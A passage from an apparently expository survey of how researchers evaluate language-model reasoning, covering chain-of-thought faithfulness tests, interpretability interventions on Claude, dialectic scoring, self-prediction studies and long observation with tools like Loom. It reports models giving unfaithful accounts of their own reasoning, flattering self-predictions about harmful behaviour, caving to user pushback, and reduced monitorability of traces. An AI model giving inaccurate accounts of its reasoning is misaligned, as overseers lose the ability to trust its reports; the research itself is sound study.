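- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

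By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, the highest rate among the 15 models. The rate was 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (2 pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

This result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' 25% for the same Claude model, because the two figures measure different things. The hint test covers only cases where a known influence has changed the answer, and measures how often the trace mentions that influence. The paired test counts all questions, and most ordinary questions probably contain nothing that would lead a good model to a wrong answer. A model could therefore do very well on the paired test and still rarely acknowledge an influence when there is one. The paired test also depends on wrong answers, so it would not detect a model that reached the right answer to both questions through reasoning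 it did not describe.

The contradictions might also arise because changing the order of the names affects which facts a model recalls, and the model then reasons faithfully from different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues found that for the typical model, only the argument changed in 18% of the unfaithful pairs. Differences in recall can't explain those pairs. In about half the unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed. The researchers suspect that models often choose facts to suit the answer, but the evidence is less clear for these pairs.

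### Whether evaluators should score the steps

Nwadike and colleagues know about these results but still want evaluators to score traces, because outsiders usually cannot look inside the leading models and the trace may be all they have. They propose measuring and improving faithfulness rather than requiring it before a trace can be used. To assess validity, they prefer mechanical checks, such as verifying the arithmetic or running a proof through a proof checker, and consider a judge's opinion of the steps weaker evidence.

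Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to stop calling this text reasoning or thinking. They point out that training doesn't usually reward sound steps, and that text resembling a person's rough work need not serve the same function. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" in its model's traces. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person who says "aha" has had a sudden change of mind, but the model has no such internal state, and the only difference the next time it runs is one more word in its input.

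This last argument seems hasty. The network has to compute something before it produces "aha", and that computation could include detecting a mistake. The extra word could also lead the model to try another method. Experiments like those Lanham and colleagues ran could test whether either happens.

Their experimental evidence is stronger. According to Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati's group showed that replacing correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not lower a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a correct solution. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the text helps the model retrieve a good answer from what it learned in training, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory, and that the meaning of the words may not matter. That would explain the results with dots and irrelevant traces.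 It fits less well with the arithmetic experiment, where better traces led to better answers, though related words could also make a good answer easier to retrieve than unrelated words do.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. When Quanta Magazine asked whether OpenAI's proof of a well-known mathematical result had relied on outside software, he said the model was reasoning as a human would and that anyone could read its chain of thought. But OpenAI had published only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw traces, so outsiders have run most of these tests on smaller or older models, and the results may not carry over.

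The two camps agree more than they appear to. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls from their criticism because a tool call has an effect outside the model and so must mean something. Nwadike and colleagues include tool calls and programs among the steps they want to score. The camps disagree mainly about free text, where the evidence supports a rule that Arcuschin and colleagues suggest. Under this rule, a flaw in the trace is a good reason to distrust the answer, but finding no flaws is a poor reason to certify it. A flawless trace still shows that the model can produce a correct argument, which may be all an evaluator of mathematics needs.

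People who monitor models for misconduct need the trace to contain some sign of the behaviour they are looking for, such as a plan to cheat or a remark about being tested, even if it leaves out much else. Researchers call this property monitorability, and it requires less than full faithfulness. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces are less monitorable.

### Reading DeepSeek-R1 closely

Evaluators can also learn from reading many traces without changing them. For *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, researchers read DeepSeek-R1's traces by hand to find recurring patterns, then had GPT-4o label 400 traces and inspected the labels. The traces were responses to math problems, questions with misleading context, confusing sentences and harmful requests.

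The reasoning had the same structure throughout. The model restates the problem, breaks it into parts and reaches a first answer, then reconsiders that answer one or more times before giving a final answer. The reconsideration accounts for most of the difference in reasoning length between tasks.

Some written reasoning achieves very little. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. DeepSeek-R1 quickly gets the total of 3, then repeatedly rechecks what "half that much" refers to and reaches the same conclusion each time. Researchers call this rumination. A harder problem is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. The model treats the three as one block and gets 5! × 3! = 720, which is correct. It later fixes one person's seat and gets 240, then 480, and keeps returning to these attempts for about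 20 cycles.

The 240 comes from 2 × 5!, which assumes that the fixed person sits between the two friends. A reader can see that the model left out the cases where that person sits at either end of the group. Counting all three positions gives 720 again.

This study began with observation, but it also compared the traces with a list of stages in human problem-solving, from defining the problem through planning and monitoring to checking the solution. The researchers concluded that DeepSeek-R1 does not monitor its progress as people do, because it keeps re-examining things it has just confirmed. That conclusion assumes that any monitoring would appear in the text. If much of the text has little effect on the answer, a repeated sentence may reflect the style that training rewarded more than it reflects doubt. The researchers also note that DeepSeek's training data was probably heavily filtered,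 which could explain why the traces look human.

Their measure of rumination, which counts repeated five-word sequences, rises with problem difficulty. This finding about the text is solid, but the structure is not common to all reasoning models. Qwen3 writes in a similar way, while OpenAI's gpt-oss writes very differently.

### Making a model answer objections

*Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2026) presents SIEV, a method based on dialectics, the philosophical tradition in which reasoning moves from a thesis to an opposing antithesis and then to a synthesis that resolves the conflict. SIEV uses this structure instead of relying on the trace that a model happens to write. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second copy of the model must attack the answer, even if it thinks the answer is correct, and propose a better one. The first copy then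 sees the attack and updates its answer.

Abbasloo tested 21 models on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, and on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. These are some of the GSM8K results:

| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Attack gave a different answer | Dialectic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.1% | 93.6% | 95.5% | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 77.5 |
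| o3-mini | 96.1% | 91.6% | 29.4% | 72.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 96.4% | 56.2% | 85.2% | 53.7 |

The models' scores are almost level on their first answers but far apart after the attack, a real difference in behaviour that ordinary scoring would miss. Abbasloo takes a large drop as a sign of fragile reasoning that replays familiar patterns. But the last prompt is an instruction to update the answer in light of another agent's comments, so a model whose reasoning was sound might still give way out of deference. The procedure also can't raise scores much on problems that models nearly always get right. GPT-5-chat could gain at most 3.6 points but lose up to 96.4.

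The dialectic score multiplies the share of correct final answers by a factor that depends on the attacks:

score = final accuracy × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of attacks with a different answer)

For o3-mini, this gives 91.6 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.294) = 72.2, a lower score than GPT-5's, although o3-mini ended with many more correct answers. The formula has a sensible purpose, since a model that never faces a real objection has not been tested much. But when the first answer to a sum is right, any different answer is wrong, so the formula penalizes o3-mini for not producing wrong answers. This is a flaw in the model, rather than in the score, only if one accepts dialectics as the standard for arithmetic. Dialectics seems better suited to questions with more than one defensible answer. Abbasloo acknowledges that the method doesn't measure the quality of the objections and cannot certify genuine reasoning.

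### Asking a model about itself

Asking a model how it would respond to an objection would be much simpler. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether such answers are useful. One of its nine evaluations measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushes back. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would do so 0% of the time in every subject, which was wrong and gave no indication of the subjects in which it was most likely to change its answer.

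The main measure is a correlation, which is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour and 0 if they carry no such information. The averages over all the evaluations and 12 model set-ups were:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model and questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
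| The average of what other models predicted about themselves | 0.35 |
| The average of how other models behaved | 0.53 |

The last figure is the most striking but not the fairest comparison, because it uses measurements of real behaviour, while the model had only the questions. The third row is more informative about self-knowledge. Asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking the model about itself, so its answer probably drew on a general idea of how AI systems behave. Averaging several models' predictions also removes some random error, which may account for part of the 0.35. But when Blandfort and Pawar compared individual models' predictions with every model's behaviour, the predictions fitted a model's own behaviour hardly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 compared with 0.25).

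Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. When the behaviour was harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

These predictions concern tendencies over many situations, so they don't show whether a trace correctly reports how a model reached a particular answer. Unlike a prediction about future behaviour, a trace can help produce the answer that follows it. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting what they had trained on, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

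## Evidence from inside the network

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. Each layer takes the previous layer's numbers as input and changes them, and the model calculates its next word from the final list. If a model completes the Johansson sentence by working out the year 1984, something in the activations should represent 1984 before the answer appears, and the answer should depend on that representation. Researchers with access to the network can check both without relying on what the model writes.

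The activation of a single unit is hard to interpret because most units in a network respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that tend to appear when the text involves a particular concept, such as Texas. They can also train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict something from the activations alone, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network requires care.

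Causal intervention provides stronger evidence. A researcher changes some activations while the model is running and observes the effect on its output. A typical test has four steps:

1. Propose an intermediate quantity that the model might compute, such as the year 1984.
2. Find a pattern of activation that seems to represent it.
3. Change that pattern and leave the rest alone.
4. Check whether the answer changes in the way the proposal predicts.

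Researchers have to predict a specific change in the answer, because damage to almost any part of a network can produce a wrong one. If they replaced the network's representation of 1984 with that of 1988 and the answer changed from the United States to South Korea, which hosted the 1988 Summer Olympics, that would be strong evidence that the model had used the year.

### A hidden step through Texas

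Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or in one step, through a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

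The researchers first built a replacement model, an approximate copy in which 30 million features replace some of the original's harder-to-read parts. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. For a given prompt, the researchers then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others and how they contributed to the answer. They labelled each feature by looking at texts that activate it, and grouped features with related meanings.

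The graph for the Dallas prompt contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested this hypothesis by changing the groups of features in Claude itself.

| Change | What the two-step account predicts | Claude's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin | Austin |
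| Suppress "Dallas" | A capital, but of the wrong state | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Something other than a capital | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento | Sacramento |

Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland changed Claude's answer. This should not have happened if Claude had relied only on an association between Dallas and Austin. The graph also contained direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Claude was using both this shortcut and the two-step route through Texas. Yang and colleagues excluded questions open to shortcuts, but the graph suggests there may not be a single route to identify.

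### Addition by two paths

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude adds 36 and 59. Claude used two paths at once, rather than adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as people learn to do at school. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, with a feature that acts like an entry in a memorized table, to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer.

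The labels for these features are unusually well supported because the researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. They drew a second graph for this longer conversation and found the same features contributing to the answer. Claude had evidently learned to explain addition from written explanations but learned to add in some other way, so its explanation was not a faithful report. The graph leaves out much of the computation, so some carrying may also have taken place, but the paths in the graph are enough to produce the answer.

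Recall was therefore only part of Claude's method, and the estimate could be off by several units without making the answer wrong. An evaluator who checked only for the answer 95 would miss how Claude reached it, and one who checked whether Claude carried digits would conclude that it could not add properly.

The two cases are among the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The cases show that such processes exist in one model, but not how common they are.

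### How much a model can work out before it writes

A behavioural test can roughly estimate how much a model computes without writing anything down. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) had models show the answer to a problem by the language in which they began their reply. In one item, the model must respond to an unrelated task in another language, such as Italian, if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The model has to compare the sums before it writes its first word, because that word reveals the answer.

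The benchmark has 4,000 items in eight areas, including arithmetic, cause and effect, and other people's beliefs. The correct language is never English, so a model also has to override its tendency to reply in the language of the question. None of the 18 models tested were reasoning models. GPT-4.5 scored highest at 74.7%, while Grok-2 scored 67.2% and Llama 4 Scout only 11.5%.

In a smaller version of the test where English was always correct, the models averaged 86.5%. Hagendorff and Fabi take this as evidence that the models were not simply treating the wording as a cue to switch languages. The result rules out a model that always switches, but a model that switches only when it is sure and otherwise stays in English would score even higher on this version than on the original.

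The two versions are more informative together. If a model ignored the conditions and switched languages at some fixed rate, its scores on the two would add up to about 100%. GPT-4.5, with its 74.7%, would then have scored about 25% on the English version, far below the average, so it was almost certainly responding to the conditions. A score of 11.5% is weak evidence about reasoning, because a model that knew most of the answers but usually replied in English would get the same score.

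A further test used sums of increasing size. The model had to reply in English if a sum equalled a stated number, and otherwise in another language. The stated number was always wrong, so a model could score 100% by always following the second instruction. GPT-4o mini averaged 85.8% on this test, compared with 39.9% on the main benchmark, and Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that it used a shortcut. They say they cannot reliably tell when models do this. The benchmark is therefore decent evidence that the better models of early 2025 could solve short problems silently, but it doesn't show what they computed to reach their answers.

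### A shared workspace

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced one prompt at a time. A later study of Anthropic's Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), looked for a general form in which models hold intermediate results. The study draws on global workspace theory in neuroscience, which proposes that the brain does most of its processing in separate specialised systems and makes a small part of the results available to all of them, and that people can report and reason with that part. The study takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

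The researchers developed a tool that they call the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation would tend to make the model say. Let h be the activations at some layer and h_final the activations at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. The tool first measures how much a small change in h alters h_final, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

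It then multiplies the activations by J and by W, the table of numbers that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into scores for each word. Apart from some rescaling,

word scores = W × J × h

The averaging is meant to find concepts the model could put into words in many situations, not only the word it is about to write. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gave a high score to "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

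Each word corresponds to a direction in the activations, and the researchers could swap the strengths of two directions. If the activations had a strength of 8 in the "spider" direction and 1 in the "ant" direction, the researchers would set these to 1 and 8 and leave everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, the same kind of swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

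The researchers tested whether swapping the "spider" direction changes the answer only because that direction already contains some of the answer "8". They also swapped the answers directly, at different depths in the network. Swapping the intermediate concept worked only if they did it earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had an answer. In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens also showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of its ranking in that order.

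#### Whether these directions are special

The lens does not pick up most of what makes up the activations that represent a concept. To test which part affects the model's answers, the researchers built representations of the intermediate concepts by another method and split each into a verbalizable part, which the lens picks up, and a remainder. The verbalizable part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variation. Swapping only that part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the verbalizable part later in the network, the rate for the remainder fell to 6%.

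The study's best evidence for a workspace is that a small part of the representation had most of the effect on the answer, and the rest seemed to work mainly through it. Finding a pattern that affects an answer would be weaker evidence, because many methods can do that.

Not every task depends on this part. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read the question.

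| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence added switches language | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, reason from it, continue the passage or spot the French sentence. But changing the word affected only the naming and the reasoning. A researcher who had only read the activations would probably have concluded that the model used the word in all four tasks.

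The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest verbalizable directions at each point in the text, except those for words the model was likely to say next. With the strongest version of this suppression, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while the model still did well at judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. On school arithmetic problems, it lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Written steps can apparently replace results that the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations, which supports the view that a trace serves as working memory.

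#### What the study leaves open

The study describes the tasks that need the workspace as flexible and the others as automatic, but this division does not fit all the results. Suppression badly hurt performance on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but barely affected MMLU, which also tests a lot of factual knowledge. MMLU is multiple choice, while TriviaQA requires the model to produce an answer, so some of the effect may come from generating an answer rather than from reasoning. The researchers say they cannot predict whether a new task will use the workspace, and suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't. But then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the workspace would be true by definition, not a discovery.

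The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the model relates these concepts. Roughly the first third of the network gives noisy results, and the researchers can't make sense of some results from later layers.

Failed swaps are hard to interpret. In another experiment, the researchers swapped countries, animals, months or numbers across 16 kinds of question, such as the capital or language of a country. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of numbers worked poorly, either because the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace or because the lens may use the wrong direction for them.

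### Whether a model can report a change

Intervention can also test what a model says about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers added a pattern representing a known concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. To get a pattern for "all caps", they subtracted the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for one in capital letters. When they injected this pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

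Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial models reported one. The model also reported that something was there before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the concept. These reports therefore sometimes depend on the activations, although the researchers call the ability highly unreliable and warn that the model may have made up other details. A model that can occasionally detect an unusual concept may still be unable to describe how it adds, as the answer about carrying shows.

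### How much the researcher still assumes

The Texas experiment began with an assumption about the steps the model would take. Lindsey and colleagues chose a question with a known middle step, looked for that step, and predicted what would happen if they changed it. The spider experiment worked the same way. If a model solved such a question through a quantity nobody had thought of, a test for the expected quantity could at best fail to find it.

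Lindsey and colleagues reply that attribution graphs do not require a researcher to name the steps in advance, and they give examples that surprised them. In one, Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". They expected Claude to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When they injected a different planned word in 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined. They did not record their expectations beforehand, so their surprise is a subjective report, but the experiment does not depend on it.

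Researchers still have to label the features they find, even surprising ones, and a short label can leave out what a feature responds to. One of the features grouped under "Texas", for example, is active on text about law and government in Texas. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) mentions studies of a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes gave very different results depending on whether the researchers described the game in terms of black and white or in terms of "my turn" and "your turn". Friedman and Duede worry that a probe for truth might likewise have found what is widely believed, since true statements and widely believed ones are mostly the same in the data.

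The replacement model is another source of error because it does not reproduce the original exactly. It also copies the original's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, without explaining it. When Claude had to give the opposite of "small", an important step seemed to work by changing what the model attended to, which the graph could not show. Intervening in the original model helps to check the graph, but not all the results are independent confirmation. With the technique that Lindsey and colleagues used, some effects on other features are bound to match the graph, so the researchers rely most on changes in the final answer.

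Interventions can also push a network into a state it would never reach on its own. In one experiment, to turn a request for an opposite into a request for a synonym, researchers had to inject the synonym features at six times their normal strength. The answer changed as predicted and was in the right language, which random damage would be very unlikely to cause. But the experiment is stronger evidence that the network can respond to such a signal than that it normally receives one.

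A circuit found on one prompt may not operate on another. In the English, French and Chinese versions of the "small" question, 20 of the 27 features that the researchers classed as multilingual were active in all three, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three graphs. However, the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998, as it should if the model uses the same table. Checks like this provide evidence that a finding from one prompt reflects a general method. Like behavioural tests, they require researchers to vary the context.

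### Whether internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that looking inside a model is not enough to tell what state it is in. They mainly criticise research that looks for beliefs. Researchers start with a list of conditions, such as that a belief should usually be true, fit with other beliefs, occur across subjects and guide behaviour. If an internal representation meets these conditions, they conclude that it is a belief.

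People can accept a claim without believing it. A defence lawyer may treat a client as innocent throughout a trial, and this acceptance will guide what the lawyer does and fit with the rest of the case. The main difference between acceptance and belief is that belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across settings, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. A probe that finds "the client is innocent" during the trial could be detecting either one, so researchers have to check other settings too.

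Friedman and Duede draw on a similar argument about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues (2017), who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. People knew what to look for in a feather because they had first seen birds fly. Friedman and Duede accept that research on internal mechanisms is worth doing, but they think that studying behaviour across varied contexts should guide it and will explain more of what people want to know.

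The argument is persuasive for beliefs and intentions, which people define partly by how they show up in different circumstances, but it is less persuasive against the claim about addition. A complete account of the calculation would show whether Claude carries the 1, without any theory of belief. Behaviour might not help much here, because a model that carries and a model that uses two paths could give the same answer to every sum.

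The main advantage of intervention is that it can distinguish between models that reach the same answer in different ways. Two models might both answer "Austin", one by first identifying Texas and the other by association. Replacing the internal representation of Texas with that of California would change only the first model's answer. Similarly, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that conversation alone cannot distinguish real introspection from a plausible invention. Changing the activations can, because a report that depends on the model's internal state should change when that state does.

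Experiments inside the network still depend on evidence from behaviour, though. Researchers judged the Texas experiment by whether Claude wrote "Sacramento", and they labelled the features by the kinds of text that activate them. Outsiders cannot run such experiments on most leading commercial models, so they can evaluate those models only by their behaviour.

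## Long, close observation by individual researchers

Some researchers study a model's behaviour by working with it for months and reading what it writes, without deciding beforehand what to measure. This approach, called immersive observation, involves long sessions and many kinds of text, such as story continuations, imitated forum comments, code and the model's discussion of its own answers. A habit that appears in all of these probably comes from the model rather than from one type of prompt.

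Observers also save the text whenever something interesting happens. A language model usually works only from its fixed parameters and the text so far, so restoring that text and the settings returns the model to the same point. The observer can then have it continue 20 times to see whether the behaviour was a fluke, or change one sentence to see whether it disappears. This is less reliable with commercial models, because a company may alter a model or add hidden instructions without notice.

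### Loom

Janus, the writer who tested GPT-3 on sorting lists, spent hundreds of hours with that model and built a tool called Loom to explore its output. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe Loom's design without naming it. OpenLoom's later *Standard for Loom Interfaces* traces the idea to their paper.

A program picks each new piece of text at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many continuations. An ordinary interface shows one continuation, while Loom keeps several and lets the user continue any of them, which produces a tree. The user can look at the whole tree or read a single branch from beginning to end.

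Branching at regular intervals works badly because when a model gives one word a probability of over 99%, forcing it to use another will usually produce nonsense. Reynolds and McDonell suggest collecting different next words until their combined probability passes a threshold, such as 90%. After "The capital of France is", the model might give "Paris" 99%, so the tree would not branch. After "She opened the door and saw", three words might have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 25%, so the tree would split at least three ways.

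Such a tree shows where the text could still go several ways and where it is nearly settled, which can help locate a mistake. If all the wrong answers to an arithmetic problem come from branches where the model miscopied a number in its first line, the later steps are probably sound.

The tool also makes it easy to overrate a model. Reynolds and McDonell's five test users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3 and found it surprisingly easy to keep long stories coherent, partly because they could choose among continuations. Suppose each passage has a 50% chance of making sense. The model would write ten sensible passages in a row about once in 1,024 attempts. If a user sees four versions of each passage and keeps a sensible one, the chance of completing all ten is (15/16)¹⁰, or 52%. The finished story would show that the model can write such passages, but it would greatly exaggerate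 how often the model does so alone. Observers can prevent this by reporting how many versions they discarded.

*Janus' GPT Wrangling*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes GPT-3 stories in which the characters come to suspect that they are fictional. According to janus, this usually starts with a mistake. If a woman in a Victorian story takes out a mobile phone, the model has to predict how a text containing that scene would continue. A dream or a simulation would explain the phone, so the characters start discussing whether they are in one. The article calls its main example a "rigged demo" because janus picked a favourite from many versions and the article quotes only its best parts, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. A researcher could test janus's explanation by inserting such mistakes into half of a set of otherwise identical stories and comparing how often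 the characters in each half begin to question their world.

### Models as simulators

In September 2022, janus published an account of language models that came out of this work. GPT-3 would write a villain's plan as readily as a hero's and abandon both when the scene changed, so it did not fit well with the idea of advanced AI as an agent with goals, which was how writers on AI safety had mostly imagined it.

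Janus called the model a simulator and the characters it generates simulacra, comparing the model to the laws of physics, which apply to both a falling rock and a person crossing the road and have no goals. A base model is likewise a rule for how text continues, and the prompt supplies the starting conditions. Janus wrote that the word "simulator" had come naturally after hours of generating text, and only afterwards listed the term's advantages.

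On this account, a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to its own, so a wrong answer may reflect the simulated character's skill rather than the model's. Suppose a prompt describes a boy who is bad at arithmetic, and the model completes his homework with 7 × 8 = 54. If the model writes 56 when the prompt describes a mathematician instead, the error came from simulating the boy. If it still writes 54, the error is more likely to be the model's own. Nostalgebraist's example of a test-taker who plays a weak student illustrates the same idea, and Marks and colleagues later applied a similar one to assistants.

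The account helps suggest such tests, but anyone can make it fit the results afterwards by crediting successes to the model and blaming failures on the character. To avoid this, researchers have to predict which prompts will do better before trying them. The account also doesn't explain how a model works out what a character would write, such as whether it calculates the mathematician's 56 or recalls it.

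Janus developed the account for base models, and some of janus's observations show that further training changes how a model behaves. When asked for a random number, an older version of GPT-3 gave varied answers. A newer version, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, nearly always gave 63 when the request was worded in one particular way, and most of its other answers were 66. With a different wording, it favoured a different number. Both versions had the same setting for randomness, so janus attributed the change to the training.

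Anyone with access to both versions could easily have repeated the observation, but its cause is less certain because the versions may have differed in other ways. A better test would compare copies of one model saved just before and just after the training on feedback, though outsiders rarely have such copies.

### From an observation to an experiment

In December 2023, Feuillade-Montixi and Kees proposed a research programme that joins observation of this kind to experiments. It has three stages:

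1. In a field study, the researcher interacts with a model at length and looks for interesting behaviour, with no fixed hypothesis.
2. The researcher goes back to the saved text where the behaviour appeared and tries "what if" variations, changing one part at a time to see which parts matter.
3. The researcher tests the resulting hypothesis in an experiment on many cases.

In animal research, the second stage usually requires new subjects and a new experiment, but a researcher studying a language model can complete the first two stages in one session. Feuillade-Montixi and Kees therefore recommend spending considerable time on variations before paying for a large experiment.

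They also warn researchers not to confuse the model with a character the prompt evokes. They criticise a study in which Anthropic asked a model whether it would make various political and religious statements, because how a question is phrased affects what kind of person the model predicts will answer it.

An invented example shows how the programme might work. A researcher asks a model whether 91 is prime. The model correctly answers that it is not, because 7 × 13 = 91. When the researcher politely expresses doubt, the model apologises and agrees that 91 is prime. The researcher then returns the conversation to the point just before expressing doubt, tries several different second messages, and collects 20 replies to each.

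| Researcher's second message | What changed | Replies that drop the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I may be wrong, but isn't 91 prime?" | Nothing | 12 of 20 |
| "No, 91 is prime." | Tone | 11 of 20 |
| "My teacher may be wrong, but she thinks 91 is prime." | Speaker | 16 of 20 |
| "I may be wrong, but isn't 91 prime? You can't divide it by 2, 3 or 5." | Evidence | 19 of 20 |
| "Could you explain that again?" | No doubt expressed | 0 of 20 |

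If the model drops its answer 60% of the time, the count in 20 replies will typically vary by about two either way, so the result for tone doesn't indicate a difference, and the result for the speaker could easily be luck. The result for evidence is harder to explain by chance. It is also interesting because the evidence is true but irrelevant, since the numbers that matter are 7 and 13.

The researcher can also branch from a conversation where the model has already given in and ask it to multiply 7 by 13. If it answers 91, it can still do the calculation that refutes the claim it accepted, so its arithmetic is not the problem.

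The researcher chose these variations after seeing how the model reacted to one question, so the pattern may not extend to other questions. The researcher should write down the prediction that weak evidence matters and tone does not, then run an experiment on several hundred new questions, including some that the model first got wrong. A model that gives up 60% of both its right and wrong answers is responding to the doubt whether or not its answer was right. One that gives up 10% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones is probably using the doubt as a reason to check its work.

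Janus has done part of this for at least one observation, that base models can often identify the author of a text. In a comment included in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus describes giving the base version of GPT-4 two comments from a forum discussion. The model assigned the correct author a probability of about 92% for a comment by the writer gwern and about 6% for one by Beth Barnes. Janus offered to share the code and prompts.

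Another user replied that gwern, with more than 11,000 comments on the forum, was an easy case. The model might also have tended to name gwern whoever the author was, which a researcher could check by giving it comments by other people. The 6% may be the more impressive result, since choosing evenly among 200 regular commenters would have given each a probability of 0.5%. But two comments are too few to show how well the model does in general.

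### Reading tens of thousands of samples

Nostalgebraist's essay on the five ways to fail a mathematics test also came out of close observation. Nostalgebraist ran a bot on the blogging site Tumblr and for a long time read every post it wrote. The bot had written 80,138 posts by 2021. Over the years, it used four models of increasing size, from 774 million to 6.1 billion parameters.

Nostalgebraist could barely notice each increase in the bot's size. After three increases, the bot seemed a little smarter, but nostalgebraist could not name anything specific it had learned to do. On average, it just wrote for longer before it stopped making sense.

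Someone who reads this much will see mistakes that a casual user misses. If a model makes a certain mistake once in every 200 samples, a person who reads 50 samples has about a 22% chance of seeing it. A person who reads 1,000 samples has over a 99% chance, and will see it about five times on average.

Nostalgebraist got the impression that these models had no stable set of skills. They would get a fact right, then wrong, then right again. In one sample, GPT-3 first reproduced an encyclopedia article about a Harry Potter film almost word for word. It then invented a plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in a hospital, and ended with a bland review recommending the film.

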